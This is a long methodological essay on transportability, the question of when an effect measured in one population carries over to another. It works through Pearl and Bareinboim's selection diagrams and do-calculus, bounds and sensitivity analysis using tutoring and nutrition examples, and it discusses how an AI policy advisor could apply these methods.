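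Mediation analysis also can't show that a factor matters if that factor never varied. If every mother in the Tamil Nadu programme had controlled her family's food, the Indian data could not have shown that this control was necessary. Planners would have needed data from a second place where mothers lacked it, or knowledge from outside the programme.

Advisors can therefore escape the circle if they only need to know whether an intervention could work in the target, but escaping it is harder if they need to know how large the effect will be, because that depends on the whole mix of support factors. They can use a causal diagram to mark a missing support factor as a difference between source and target, but only after somebody has thought of that factor.

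### Policy transfer as an analogy

Another response is to ask for less than proof. A recent philosophical model treats policy transfer as reasoning by analogy: policymakers start from an established success in one place and infer that the same intervention is likely to succeed in another. The model lays out the steps they should go through, and analysts can also use it to find where a past transfer went wrong. For tutoring, a careful version of the argument might run:

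1. Tutoring raised reading scores in the source.
2. It did so because trained tutors corrected children's mistakes.
3. The target has trained tutors, and nothing known about the town would prevent them from doing the same.
4. Tutoring will probably raise reading scores in the target.

The council needs to show only that the programme will probably work, so it doesn't need a complete list of support factors. An unknown factor might still spoil the result, and the council can weigh that risk against the cost of the programme. In an analogy, a difference between places counts against the transfer only if it affects the explanation in the second step. The council can therefore ignore its town's coastal location, which has no bearing on that explanation.

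But the argument is only as good as that explanation. India and Bangladesh were alike in many ways, including high rates of malnutrition. Listing more such similarities would have made the analogy look stronger without showing who did the shopping. Thinking in analogies makes it easier to see that an explanation is needed, but the advisor still has to find it.

### What an advisor could find in the documents

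The reports on California and Bangladesh contain the kind of evidence a horizontal search needs, but most of it is outside the tables of main effects. The chapters on implementation cover teachers' credentials, the growth-chart test and the share of children who never received food. Software that keeps only the main results, as the World Bank's does when it prepares trials for ImpactAI, would discard most of this evidence. An advisor could instead extract who delivered the programme, what training and space they had, which steps were supposed to lead to the outcome and where people said those steps failed.

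An AI advisor should keep an evaluator's explanations separate from the evaluator's measurements. The fall in credentials in California was measured, but the claim that it held back test scores is a hypothesis. The advisor should also record a factor as unknown when a report doesn't mention it. A tutoring report may leave out training because every tutor in the town had it and nobody thought it worth writing down.

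Evidence about the target will often be in documents unrelated to the intervention. Cartwright quotes Howard White, who prepared the World Bank's evaluations in Bangladesh, as saying that the mother-in-law effect was found by "reading anthropological literature". The figures on who shops and cooks came from a national health survey. An advisor that searched only for nutrition programmes would have found neither, but one that first listed the steps by which food reaches a child could have searched for "who buys food in rural Bangladesh". A language model could also run the premortem and suggest support factors that no report mentions, but these would be guesses that somebody in the target would have to check.

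The vertical search broadens a finding by restating its conditions in a form that other towns can meet in their own way. For example, a council that has no trained tutors might realise that its retired teachers would do if it read that "teaching by someone who knows how to correct a child's reading mistakes raises reading scores". Language models too readily produce broad summaries such as "tutoring raises reading scores", which drops the condition about the teacher's skill.

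## The formal conditions for carrying an effect to another population

Once the council has listed the ways its town may differ from the towns in the tutoring trials, it still needs to know which differences change the expected gain and whether it can correct for them. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out exact rules for this. Their 2014 paper, *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, describes transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from experiments to a new population where researchers can only observe what people already do.

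They complain that the older literature mostly lists "threats", reasons a result might not carry over, and rarely states the assumptions under which it would. Researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because naming a threat sounds prudent and stating an assumption invites criticism.

### Causal diagrams and the do-operator

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For tutoring, let Z be whether a pupil is behind in reading at the start of the year, X whether the pupil gets tutoring, and Y the score at the end. Outside a trial, pupils who are behind are more likely to get tutoring, so the diagram has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. It stands for three equations:

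being behind: z = f(u₁)

tutoring: x = g(z, u₂)

final score: y = h(z, x, u₃)

Each of the functions f, g and h is a mechanism that sets the value of one variable, and each u covers everything else that influences that variable. The analyst doesn't need to know the form of the functions, but makes strong claims by leaving arrows out. Leaving out Z → Y, for example, would mean that being behind affects the final score only by making tutoring more likely. If something unmeasured affects two variables, as keen parents might affect both tutoring and scores, the analyst joins the two variables with a dashed, two-headed arc.

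The operator do(x) represents an intervention that replaces the second equation with X = x and leaves the others unchanged, which deletes every arrow into X. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of scores if the council set everyone's tutoring to x, whereas P(y | x) is the distribution among pupils whose tutoring is already x.

These can be very different. Suppose half the pupils in a town are behind. Without tutoring, they score 80 and the others score 100. Tutoring adds 14 points for those who are behind and 6 for the rest. If parents get tutoring for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, the tutored pupils average 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 106 = 96.4 and the untutored ones 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 100 = 96. Tutoring appears to add 0.4 points. In a trial, the tutored pupils would average 100 and the untutored ones 90, a gain of 10, because assigning pupils at random removes the arrow from Z to X.

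Pearl and Bareinboim use "causal effect" to mean the whole distribution P(y | do(x)). The council is interested in the gain from tutoring, which is the difference between the distribution's average with tutoring and its average without.

### Marking where two places may differ

To compare two places, the analyst draws a selection diagram, which adds square nodes labelled S to the causal diagram the places share. An arrow S → V means that the mechanism behind the variable V might differ between source and target, either in its function or in the distribution of its background factors u. (This S is unrelated to the earlier S = 1, which marked cases that had entered an archive.) An asterisk marks the target, so P*(z) is the distribution of Z there.

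The important assumptions are the missing square nodes, because leaving S off a variable means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both places. If every variable has an S, the two places might have nothing in common, and the source experiment would be useless. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting*, a guide for epidemiologists, explains that the result carries over unchanged when the diagram has no S at all. A council that copies the 10-point average is in effect assuming a diagram with no S, probably without knowing it.

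If S points only to X, the places differ in who gets the treatment when nobody intervenes. For instance, parents in the target may be much keener on tutoring. This difference is harmless because the source trial assigned tutoring at random and the council would be assigning it too.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that when an unmeasured common cause differs between places, every mechanism it affects needs a selection node. Suppose parents' income affects both whether children start the year behind (Z) and how well they score at the end (Y), but nobody recorded it. An analyst who sees that fewer pupils are behind in the target population might add a selection node only to Z. If fewer are behind because families there are richer, Y needs one as well.

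### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim introduce their formulas with three examples. In each, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York. They have results for each value of a variable Z and notice that Z is distributed differently in New York.

In the first example Z is age, and New Yorkers are older on average. The only square node points to Z, so the analyst assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The transport formula, which combines source and target data to give the effect in the target, is

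P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's age statistics. The formula averages the trial's results, weighting each age group's result by its share of New York's population.

The same formula covers the tutoring example if the towns differ only in how many pupils are behind. In the source, half are behind and the average gain is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 6 = 10 points. In the target, only a quarter are behind, so the council should expect

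0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 6 = 8 points

Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for more than a century. Pearl and Bareinboim's contribution is to show when it is correct.

It isn't correct in their second example, where Z is language skill. Skill doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome, but it is related to age, which does, and nobody measured age. If New Yorkers are the same ages as Angelenos and simply learn the language younger, the difference in skill is irrelevant, and the right formula is

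P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

An invented example shows how far reweighting could mislead here. Suppose that half of Los Angeles is old, that the treatment adds 14 points for old people and 6 for young people, and that 80% of the old and 20% of the young are highly skilled. The average gain in Los Angeles is 10 points. It is 12.4 among the highly skilled, who are mostly old, and 7.6 among the rest. A survey then finds that 65% of New Yorkers are highly skilled, compared with 50% of Angelenos. Reweighting by skill gives an estimate for New York of 0.65 × 12.4 + 0.35 × 7.6 = 10.7.

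That answer is wrong under either of two simple explanations for the survey result. If half of New York is old but 50% of its young people are highly skilled, the true gain is still 10. If skill depends on age exactly as in Los Angeles, then 75% of New Yorkers must be old, and the true gain is 12. The survey result would be 65% in both cases. To choose a formula, the researchers have to know why the cities differ, and they can't learn that from the skill figures alone.

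In the third example the treatment itself changes Z. Z is a biological marker, such as cholesterol, through which a drug partly works, and the cities differ in how strongly the drug changes it. The formula becomes

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The weights are now P*(z | x), the distribution of the marker among New Yorkers who receive treatment x. The age formula would use the same weights for treated and untreated people, so it would omit any effect the drug has by changing the marker.

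Suppose the drug lowers the marker in 80% of the Angelenos who take it, and the marker falls by itself in 20% of those who don't. Among people whose marker falls, 70% recover with the drug and 60% without. Among the others, 30% recover with it and 20% without. In Los Angeles, the drug raises recovery from 28% to 62%, a gain of 34 points. If the marker falls in only half of the New Yorkers who take the drug, and still in 20% of those who don't, recovery there rises from 28% to 50%, a gain of 22 points. The age formula, applied to the marker, would predict a gain of only 10 points, because the drug adds 10 points within each marker group.

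This third formula needs some people in the target who already take the treatment. In a tutoring programme, for example, Z could be attendance, because tutoring helps only if pupils turn up. A council can't observe how many tutored pupils would turn up in a town that has never had tutoring, so it can't use the formula there.

### When trained tutors may be missing

The prediction of 8 points assumes that no square node points to Y, which means that pupils who start in the same position gain equally in both towns. But those gains depend on trained tutors, a support factor that the target town may lack. If the data don't record training, its effect is hidden inside the mechanism that turns tutoring into scores, so the analyst has to add S → Y.

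With that node in place, two different models of the world fit everything the advisor knows. Let z be 1 for a pupil who is behind and 0 for any other pupil, and let t be 1 where tutors are trained and 0 where they aren't. Both models use the equation

y = 100 − 20z + t(6 + 8z)x + u

where u is chance variation that averages zero. Both set t = 1 in the source. In the target, model A sets t = 1 and model B sets t = 0.

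| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the source trial, pupils behind and others | 14 and 6 | 14 and 6 |
| Share of pupils behind in the target | 25% | 25% |
| Average scores in the target today, pupils behind and others | 80 and 100 | 80 and 100 |
| Average gain if the target introduces tutoring | 8 | 0 |

Nobody in the target population has had tutoring, so x is 0 for every pupil there and the term containing t disappears. The two models therefore produce the same data. More records from the target or a more capable language model wouldn't help to choose between them, so an advisor that answers "8 points" has assumed model A.

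The missing information is the value of t. If the archive has trials from towns with and without trained tutors, the analyst can give tutor training its own node, T, and move the square node from Y to T. The formula then averages over both characteristics:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z,t P(y | do(x), z, t) P*(z, t)

Once the council finds out T for its town, the answer is either 8 points or 0, with the 0 coming from the failed trial. The formula also assumes that only training could have affected pupils' gains. If the council suspects that something else did too, the node on Y has to stay.

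It also matters that nobody in the town has ever tried tutoring. If some families already used it, for reasons unrelated to their children's scores, the council could compare tutored and untutored pupils directly and wouldn't need the source. Pearl and Bareinboim call such effects trivially transportable.

But families rarely choose tutoring for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) that the comparison is not enough if something unmeasured affects both treatment and outcome and the mechanism behind the outcome may differ between places. The causal diagram for this case is the smallest one in which transport is impossible. Their proof uses two models that are easy to restate as a tutoring example.

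Suppose half of all parents are keen, and without any intervention only keen parents get their children tutored. In the source, under both models, a child passes the reading test if the child is tutored or has keen parents, but not both. In the target, under the first model, a child passes if both are true or neither is, while under the second, every child passes. Tutoring and keen parents currently always go together in the target, so every child there passes under both models. If the council tutored every child there, half would pass under the first model and all would pass under the second.

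### The test

Let P be the observational data from the source, I the results of experiments there, and P* the observational data from the target. The effect P*(y | do(x)) is transportable if P, I and P* determine a single value for it in every model that fits the selection diagram. It is therefore not transportable if two models fit the diagram and match on P, I and P* but give different values for the effect. Proving that the effect is transportable requires a formula that computes it from P, I and P*.

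Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for finding such formulas. The rules depend on whether the diagram separates two variables, meaning that every path between them, following arrows in either direction, is blocked. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrowheads meet at that variable. In that case the path is already blocked, and fixing the variable, or something it affects, opens it. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if you know that at least one came up tails and then learn that the first was heads, you can infer that the second was tails.

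The rules are:

1. Add or drop an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z once the arrows into X are gone.
2. Exchange an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W separate Y from Z once the arrows into X and out of Z are gone.
3. Add or drop an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z once the arrows into X and Z are gone, except arrows into any part of Z that affects W.

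The analyst writes the effect in the target as P(y | do(x), s*), where s* means the square nodes, S, are set to the target. The effect is transportable if the rules of do-calculus can turn this into an expression in which no term contains both do and S. The source experiment supplies the terms without S, and observation in the target supplies the terms without do.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, go through the age example line by line:

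P(y | do(x), s*) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first line splits the population by age. The second uses rule 1, since S can reach the outcome only through age, and fixing age blocks that path. The third uses rule 3, because a treatment can't change anyone's age. The last line rewrites P(z | s*) as P*(z).

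The third step is different for the marker because the drug changes Z. The analyst can't drop do(x), but rule 2 allows P(z | x, s*) to replace P(z | do(x), s*) if nothing unmeasured affects both treatment and marker. An unmeasured cause of both the marker and the disease would make the formula invalid. Its arrow and the arrow from S both point to the marker, so conditioning on the marker opens a path from S to the disease. Bareinboim and Pearl say that no number of samples would then make the effect transportable.

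The second line of the derivation fails for tutoring when the square node points directly at the scores (S → Y), because no variable lies between them to block the path.

In many cases an analyst can skip the algebra and look for an S-admissible set, which is a set of variables that separates the square nodes from the outcome once the arrows into X are removed. If researchers measured such a set in both places, and the treatment affects none of its variables, the age formula is correct.

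### What completeness guarantees

For some diagrams, Pearl and Bareinboim's step-by-step method misses a transport formula that exists, so its failure to find one doesn't rule one out. But Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the do-calculus criterion is complete, which means that if the rules can't produce a transport formula, none exists.

The criterion doesn't specify which rules to apply or in what order, so the researchers also built an algorithm that does. It divides the problem into smaller ones by grouping variables connected by unmeasured causes. For each part, it first checks whether the source result carries over unchanged, then whether data from the target alone are enough. If neither works, it stops and returns the part of the diagram that caused the failure, from which an analyst can construct two disagreeing models like those for the trained tutors. The algorithm is also complete,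 so when it fails, the task is, in the words of the 2016 paper, "infeasible regardless of the sample size".

When a formula for carrying the effect over can be derived, it also shows what to measure. Pearl and Bareinboim give a complicated diagram for which the analyst needs only two facts about the target population and can ignore two of the variables. Knowing what to measure could be as valuable as the formula itself to an advisor that must choose which questions to ask a busy council.

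Completeness is relative to the diagram and the analyst's assumptions. The theory allows any variable to change the effect of any other, which Pearl and Bareinboim call a worst-case analysis. An analyst with good reason to believe that an effect is the same for everyone, or can only go in one direction, may be able to transport results that the algorithm rejects.

An intervention may still work in the target population when its effect is "not transportable". In the tutoring example, the town may well gain its 8 points. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, object that a yes or no leaves people with little to act on when no exact formula exists or when nobody has collected data in the target, both of which are common. They propose calculating a range for the effect instead.

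### Combining several sources

An archive usually holds many studies, and advisors such as ImpactAI average them. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes this as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". Pearl would instead draw a selection diagram for each study and take from it only the mechanisms that the study shares with the target population.

For example, suppose tutoring raises scores only by getting pupils to read every day. In one town, a trial finds that tutoring raises the share of daily readers from 20% to 60%. In another, daily readers score 15 points higher than similar pupils who don't read daily. If the target shares the first town's response to tutoring and the second town's benefit from reading, and nothing unmeasured affects both reading and scores, the council can expect tutoring to raise the average score by 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. Tutoring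 may not have raised scores by 6 points in either town, so averaging the two towns' results could give a quite different estimate.

Two sources are sometimes enough when neither would be alone. *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, by Bareinboim and Pearl, gives an example in which the goal is to find the effect of cholesterol on heart failure. Researchers in one place can run an experiment on diet, which influences cholesterol, and researchers in another can run one on a biological marker that cholesterol influences. The first experiment gives the effect of cholesterol on the marker, the second gives the effect of the marker on heart failure, and together they determine the effect of cholesterol on heart failure in a third place. The paper also gives a case where splitting the experiments between two places fails, although running both in one place would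 succeed. Bareinboim and Pearl also prove that their algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists.

Other researchers are adapting these methods for software that acts on its own. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) uses selection diagrams to help an agent choose actions in a new environment based on data from several others.

### What the advisor has to be given

None of this works on a bare question such as "Does tutoring raise reading scores?" Before an advisor can run the test, it needs:

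1. The exact intervention, outcome and target population.
2. A causal diagram that includes the likely unmeasured causes.
3. A judgement, for every variable, about whether its mechanism might differ in the target.
4. Source results broken down by the variables in the formula.
5. Data on those variables in the target.

Archives often lack the fourth item. The council's 8 points are calculated from the separate gains of 14 and 6, which nobody can recover from an average of 10. Software like the World Bank's, which keeps only a paper's main results, will often discard the separate gains.

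The breakdown also has to cover everyone in the target. If the trial enrolled no pupils with dyslexia, it provides no estimate of their gain to reweight. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) lists this requirement and several others in different statistical terms. People with the same recorded characteristics must have comparable outcomes in both places when they receive the same treatment. Both places must also deliver the intervention in the same way and measure outcomes alike. We can tell without a diagram that a programme with three sessions a week in the source and one in the target fails the delivery condition.

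One person's treatment must not affect another's outcome either, unless the diagram allows for it. For example, tutored pupils might help their friends. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) extends selection diagrams to such cases by adding a node for differences in how people are connected.

The second and third items on the list need human knowledge. In *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine*, for example, researchers wanted to apply results from two trials of opioid addiction treatments to patients outside the trials. They built a selection diagram from the trial protocols, earlier research, data and their own expertise. The researchers who specialised in addiction medicine then checked whether anything was missing. An AI advisor could draft such a diagram from documents, but for tutoring the best reviewer would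 be someone who works in the town's schools.

### Is the diagram just another assumption?

A sceptic could say that this only replaces one unknown with another, because to predict whether tutoring would work in its town, the council must first know which of the town's mechanisms match those in the source population. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, and that analysts may have only part of it.

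They reply that nobody can transfer a result without such assumptions, so it is better to state them where others can see and dispute them. Copying the 10-point average assumes that no relevant mechanism differs. Predicting 8 points assumes that the towns differ only in how many pupils are behind. A diagram shows the second assumption by having no square node on Y, and a head teacher can notice that the node is missing and ask about the tutors. A sentence such as "the evidence suggests tutoring would be effective here" is much harder to challenge.

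In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), Pearl makes a related argument against Deaton and Cartwright, who want researchers to combine trials with many other kinds of knowledge. He welcomes this but asks how anyone would tell a valid combination from an invalid one without a formal language. He quotes Cartwright's own line, "No causes in, no causes out", and argues that causal diagrams are the clearest way to express the causal assumptions this requires.

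This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true. If planners in Bangladesh had never wondered who bought the family's food, they would have left that out of their diagram, and the transfer would have passed the algorithm's test. The criticism that Pearl and Bareinboim hope for also depends on who sees the diagram. A council can't criticise the assumptions if an advisor draws the diagram internally and shows only the resulting number.

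Data can sometimes expose a mistake. If no square node belongs on Y, untutored pupils who start in the same position should get the same scores in both towns. The council can check this now by comparing its pupils with the trial's control group. If the scores differ, something that affects them must differ between the towns, although tutoring could still add the same number of points in both. Matching scores would prove little, because models A and B both predict them.

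Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025), in *Transportability without Graphs*, offer a stronger test for analysts who don't know the diagram. They compare the source trial with records of people in the target who chose the treatment for themselves. If some set of characteristics both accounts for the differences between the places and removes the bias in who chose treatment, then people with the same characteristics and treatment should have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets:

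P(y | do(x), z, source) = P(y | x, z, target)

The method searches for a set of characteristics that makes this true, assuming that two errors don't cancel out by chance. If it finds no suitable set, it gives no estimate. This makes it conservative, because it also gives no estimate in some cases where the trial result does carry over but the target's records are biased. The council can't use the method yet because its town has no tutored pupils to compare with those in the trial.

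## When the differences between places are only partly known

The council can expect a gain of 8 points if its town has trained tutors and no gain if it doesn't. Until someone finds out which is true, an advisor can report that the gain lies between 0 and 8 points. A range like this is called a bound, and it contains the true effect if its assumptions hold.

This bound would stay at 0 to 8 points however large the source trial was, unlike a confidence interval, which narrows as a trial enrols more pupils. The middle of the range isn't a best guess, because a forecast of 4 points is certain to be wrong if the town's tutors are all trained or all untrained.

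The bound assumes that untrained tutors do no harm and that no other unrecorded difference affects how much pupils gain. Without those assumptions, a selection diagram with a square node pointing at the scores does not rule out any effect of tutoring in the target. An advisor therefore has to state the assumptions behind its range.

### How large a hidden difference would have to be

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst supposes that an unmeasured difference exists and works out how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, give a simple formula for this:

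effect in the target = reweighted estimate + β × Δ

Here β is how much the effect changes per unit of the unmeasured characteristic, and Δ is the characteristic's average in the target minus its average in the source, among people who are otherwise alike. The formula assumes that the effect changes linearly with the characteristic. The unmeasured characteristic causes no error if either β or Δ is zero.

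For the council, the reweighted estimate is 8 points and the characteristic is whether a pupil's tutor is trained. Training adds 8 points to the effect, and every tutor in the source was trained. If none of the town's tutors are trained, the effect is 8 + 8 × (0 − 1) = 0. Suppose tutoring has to add at least 3 points to justify its cost. The recommendation then fails if the hidden difference removes more than 5 points, which happens when fewer than 37.5% of the town's tutors are trained. The council may be able to tell whether the share is below 37.5% without an exact count.

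Analysts often can't quantify β, so they compare the unmeasured difference with one they have measured. Pupils who are behind gain 8 points more than the others, and their share is 25 percentage points lower in the target than in the source. Multiplying the two gives 2 points, which is why the estimate fell from 10 to 8. An unmeasured difference would have to lower the estimate by four times as much to bring it to zero.

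A complete lack of trained tutors does exactly four times as much damage. The comparison shows how much the council's measured characteristics matter, but it is not evidence that the unmeasured ones matter less.

*Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) makes this kind of comparison with data from ECHO, an American research programme on children's health. An omitted characteristic 2.35 times as strong as the mother's education would make the estimated effect statistically insignificant. The characteristic would have to be much stronger to reduce the estimate to zero. Someone who knows the field still has to judge whether such a characteristic is plausible.

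The choice of limits matters a great deal. In one of Asiaee and colleagues' simulations, the range computed from β and Δ never contained the true effect when the analyst had set the limit on β too low. It always did once the limit was high enough. (These ranges left out sampling error, which would widen them.)

The council might also suspect a difference it can't name. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which the analyst assumes a gap between the outcomes of similar people in the source and the target, then subtracts it from the estimate. If similar pupils would gain 5 points less in the council's town, for whatever reason, the estimate falls from 8 to 3. The analyst repeats the calculation for a range of gaps. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings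 to Target Populations* (2026) applies the same idea to patients' health records. It lets the gap vary with how likely each patient was to have been in the trial, and tries many sizes because the right one can't be determined from the records.

### Pupils the trial never included

Some data allow a range without any guess about the size of the hidden difference. The analyst considers every model that fits the selection diagram and the source data, and finds the lowest and highest answers among them. As *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* defines it, an effect is partially transportable if there are limits ℓ and u, narrower than 0 to 1, such that

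ℓ ≤ P*(y | do(x)) ≤ u

in all of those models.

Suppose the outcome is passing a reading test. In the source trial 70% of tutored pupils passed, but the trial excluded pupils with dyslexia, who make up 10% of pupils in the target. Assume that the other 90% would do as well as the pupils in the trial. The worst case is that no pupil with dyslexia passes, and the best is that all of them do, so the pass rate with tutoring lies between

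0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 63% and 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 73%

If 60% of the town's pupils pass now, without tutoring, the gain is between 3 and 13 percentage points. The council can rule out a gain of zero without knowing anything about how tutoring affects pupils with dyslexia.

A range can also be enough to choose between options. If another programme would raise the pass rate by at most 2 points, tutoring is better even in its worst case. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* uses bounds in this way to help an agent discard options before it tries any of them.

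*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses worst cases to judge prediction rules and shows why good results in several sources can mislead. In its invented example, one rule is wrong only 1% and 4% of the time in two sources but 49% of the time in the target, because it relies on a variable whose mechanism changes there. A second rule uses only the direct causes of the outcome and is wrong 20% of the time everywhere. A third uses a consequence of the outcome and is wrong 3% to 5% of the time in all three places. Relying only on direct causes would therefore have been safe in this example, but far from the best choice.

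Reweighting can't correct for the absence of pupils with dyslexia from the source. It would have to multiply their results by their share of the target divided by their share of the source, which is 10% divided by zero. This violates the condition statisticians call overlap, or positivity, which requires every kind of person in the target to have had some chance of being in the source.

Overlap can fail gradually. If only 1% of the source pupils had dyslexia, each of them would count ten times, and in a trial of 500 the estimate for a tenth of the town would depend on five children. A regression could still produce a precise-looking number by extending the pattern from other pupils. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that analysts can in principle test for overlap, but can't test the assumption that similar people would have similar outcomes in both places.

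### Too few places to learn from

The same problem arises with places, where it is harder to fix. Suppose the archive has trials from two towns. One had trained tutors and small groups, and tutoring added 10 points. The other had neither, and tutoring added nothing. The council's town has trained tutors but large groups. If each feature adds a fixed amount, the two amounts sum to 10, but the council can't tell from the trials how much each one adds, so the gain in its town could be any number.

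*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) deals with such cases by assuming a limit on how much each feature can change the gain. If neither feature can change it by more than 8 points, then each must account for at least 2 of the 10 points, and the council can expect between 2 and 8 points. Testing thousands more pupils in the same two towns wouldn't narrow this range, but a trial in a third town with only one of the features would.

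Boyarsky and colleagues tried the method on microcredit experiments in seven countries. They used the results from six countries to predict the effect of microcredit on household revenue in the seventh, then compared the prediction with the actual result. The countries differed in interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promoted the loans. Allowing for curved effects and interactions between these features gave nine unknown terms, but six countries provide only five independent comparisons.

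They then added three assumptions in turn:

1. No term can change revenue by more than a set amount.
2. Higher interest rates don't make access to credit more beneficial.
3. No curve or combination matters more than any single feature.

The true estimates were almost the same, 79.8 revenue units in Bosnia and 80.9 in Morocco. After the first two assumptions, the range for Bosnia was still about 4,390 units wide. The third assumption narrowed it to between 37 and 127, which contains the true estimate. For Morocco, the same three assumptions left a range from −1,653 to 4,763. Morocco's lending conditions were much further outside the range tried in the other six countries.

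The Bosnia result is fragile. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between −1,070 and 1,407. The calculations also required splitting the data, and in four of seven splits nothing fit both the data and the assumptions. A weaker version of the third assumption, which compares each combination only with the features it combines, left even the sign of the effect unclear. An advisor that reported "37 to 127" without mentioning the third assumption would hide the source of nearly all the range's precision.

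### The same difference or the same ratio?

Even when the council knows that pupils in its town do worse than those in the source, it has to decide what will stay the same. Suppose 40% of pupils in the source pass the reading test without tutoring and 60% pass with it. In the council's town, only 20% pass now.

| What the advisor assumes is the same in both towns | Predicted pass rate with tutoring | Gain in percentage points |
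|---|---|---|
| The pass rate with tutoring | 60% | 40 |
| The difference in pass rates | 40% | 20 |
| The ratio of pass rates | 30% | 10 |
| The ratio of failure rates | 47% | 27 |

All four predictions use the same trial, in which tutoring multiplied the pass rate by 1.5 and the failure rate by two-thirds. Even an advisor that has decided to use a ratio therefore gets a different prediction depending on whether it applies the ratio to passes or failures. In a town where 80% of pupils already pass, assuming the same ratio of pass rates would predict that 120% pass with tutoring, so that assumption must be wrong there.

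Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure*, set out two of these assumptions formally. Let Y¹ be a person's outcome with the intervention, Y⁰ the outcome without it, X the person's measured characteristics, and E an average. Transport in mean requires

E[Y¹ | X, source] = E[Y¹ | X, target], and the same for Y⁰

while transport in effect measure, for a difference, requires only

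E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X, source] = E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X, target]

The second assumption is weaker, because it holds whenever the first does, but the reverse isn't true. Ung and colleagues note that clinicians often find it more reasonable to carry over a difference or ratio in risk than the risk itself. The council has another reason to avoid the first assumption, transport in mean, if similar untutored pupils pass less often in its town than in the source, because the assumption then fails for Y⁰.

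The weaker assumption needs more data, as two trials of psoriasis drugs illustrate. One compared etanercept with ustekinumab, and the other compared ustekinumab with a placebo. To compare etanercept with the placebo under transport in mean, an analyst can take one group from each trial and ignore ustekinumab. Under transport in effect measure, the analyst also needs the ustekinumab groups, and calculates

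(etanercept − ustekinumab) − (placebo − ustekinumab)

with the first bracket from one trial and the second from the other, after adjusting for differences between the patients. If patients in one trial would have done better on any of the drugs by the same amount, that advantage cancels out. An advisor that compares two reading programmes tested in different towns has the same choice.

Even under the weaker assumption, the trial's averages can't settle whether to carry over a difference or a ratio. Knowing how the intervention works can help. If tutoring prevents one in three of the pupils who would otherwise fail from failing, and harms nobody, the ratio of failure rates is stable and the council should expect 27 points. If nobody knows how the intervention works, the advisor should report the range of answers.

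### Two programmes with the same name

So far, tutoring has meant the same thing in both towns. But one town may run three lessons a week with a trained teacher while the other runs a homework club with volunteers. Causal abstraction, a branch of causal theory, could make this problem precise. It studies when a coarse model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Roughly, making a change in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the coarse model.

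The claim "Tutoring raises reading scores by 10 points" fails that test if trained teachers add 10 points and volunteers add none, because the coarse model combines two interventions that have different effects in the detailed model. The claim "Lessons from a trained teacher raise reading scores by 10 points" could pass, even if the lessons take place in a library in one town and a school in another.

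Felekis and colleagues have connected this theory to transportability, but their method requires the source and target to share variables, a causal diagram and interventions, all described at the same level of detail ("no change of granularity"). It therefore adds little when two programmes share only a name. Somebody must first describe both in common terms, such as the tutor's training and the number of lessons, and find out whether they are the same intervention.

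Once the descriptions match, the method adds a way to state how far the mechanisms may differ, as well as which ones. It looks for a single map from the source model to the target model that works as well as possible for the worst target within that distance. It then uses the map's remaining error to put a range around each predicted effect, even without data from the target. It builds on work such as *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), which requires a map between models to hold across a limited set of environments.

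In a simplified example, if the difference between the towns could change the gain by up to 3 points either way, the council's estimate of 8 becomes a range from 5 to 11. If the council also knows that its tutors are no better trained than those in the source town, and nothing else differs, the range is 5 to 8. In tests on simulated and ecological data, the ranges contained the true answer when the allowed distance was at least as large as the real difference. Correctly stating the direction of the difference made the ranges several times narrower in cases where they were informative both with and without it. The council still has to choose the allowed distance, and its data may not help it do so.

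### What an agent that copes with change must know

A capable AI system that learned to give good advice in new places without using diagrams would still need a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that to decide well under a wide enough range of changes, an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

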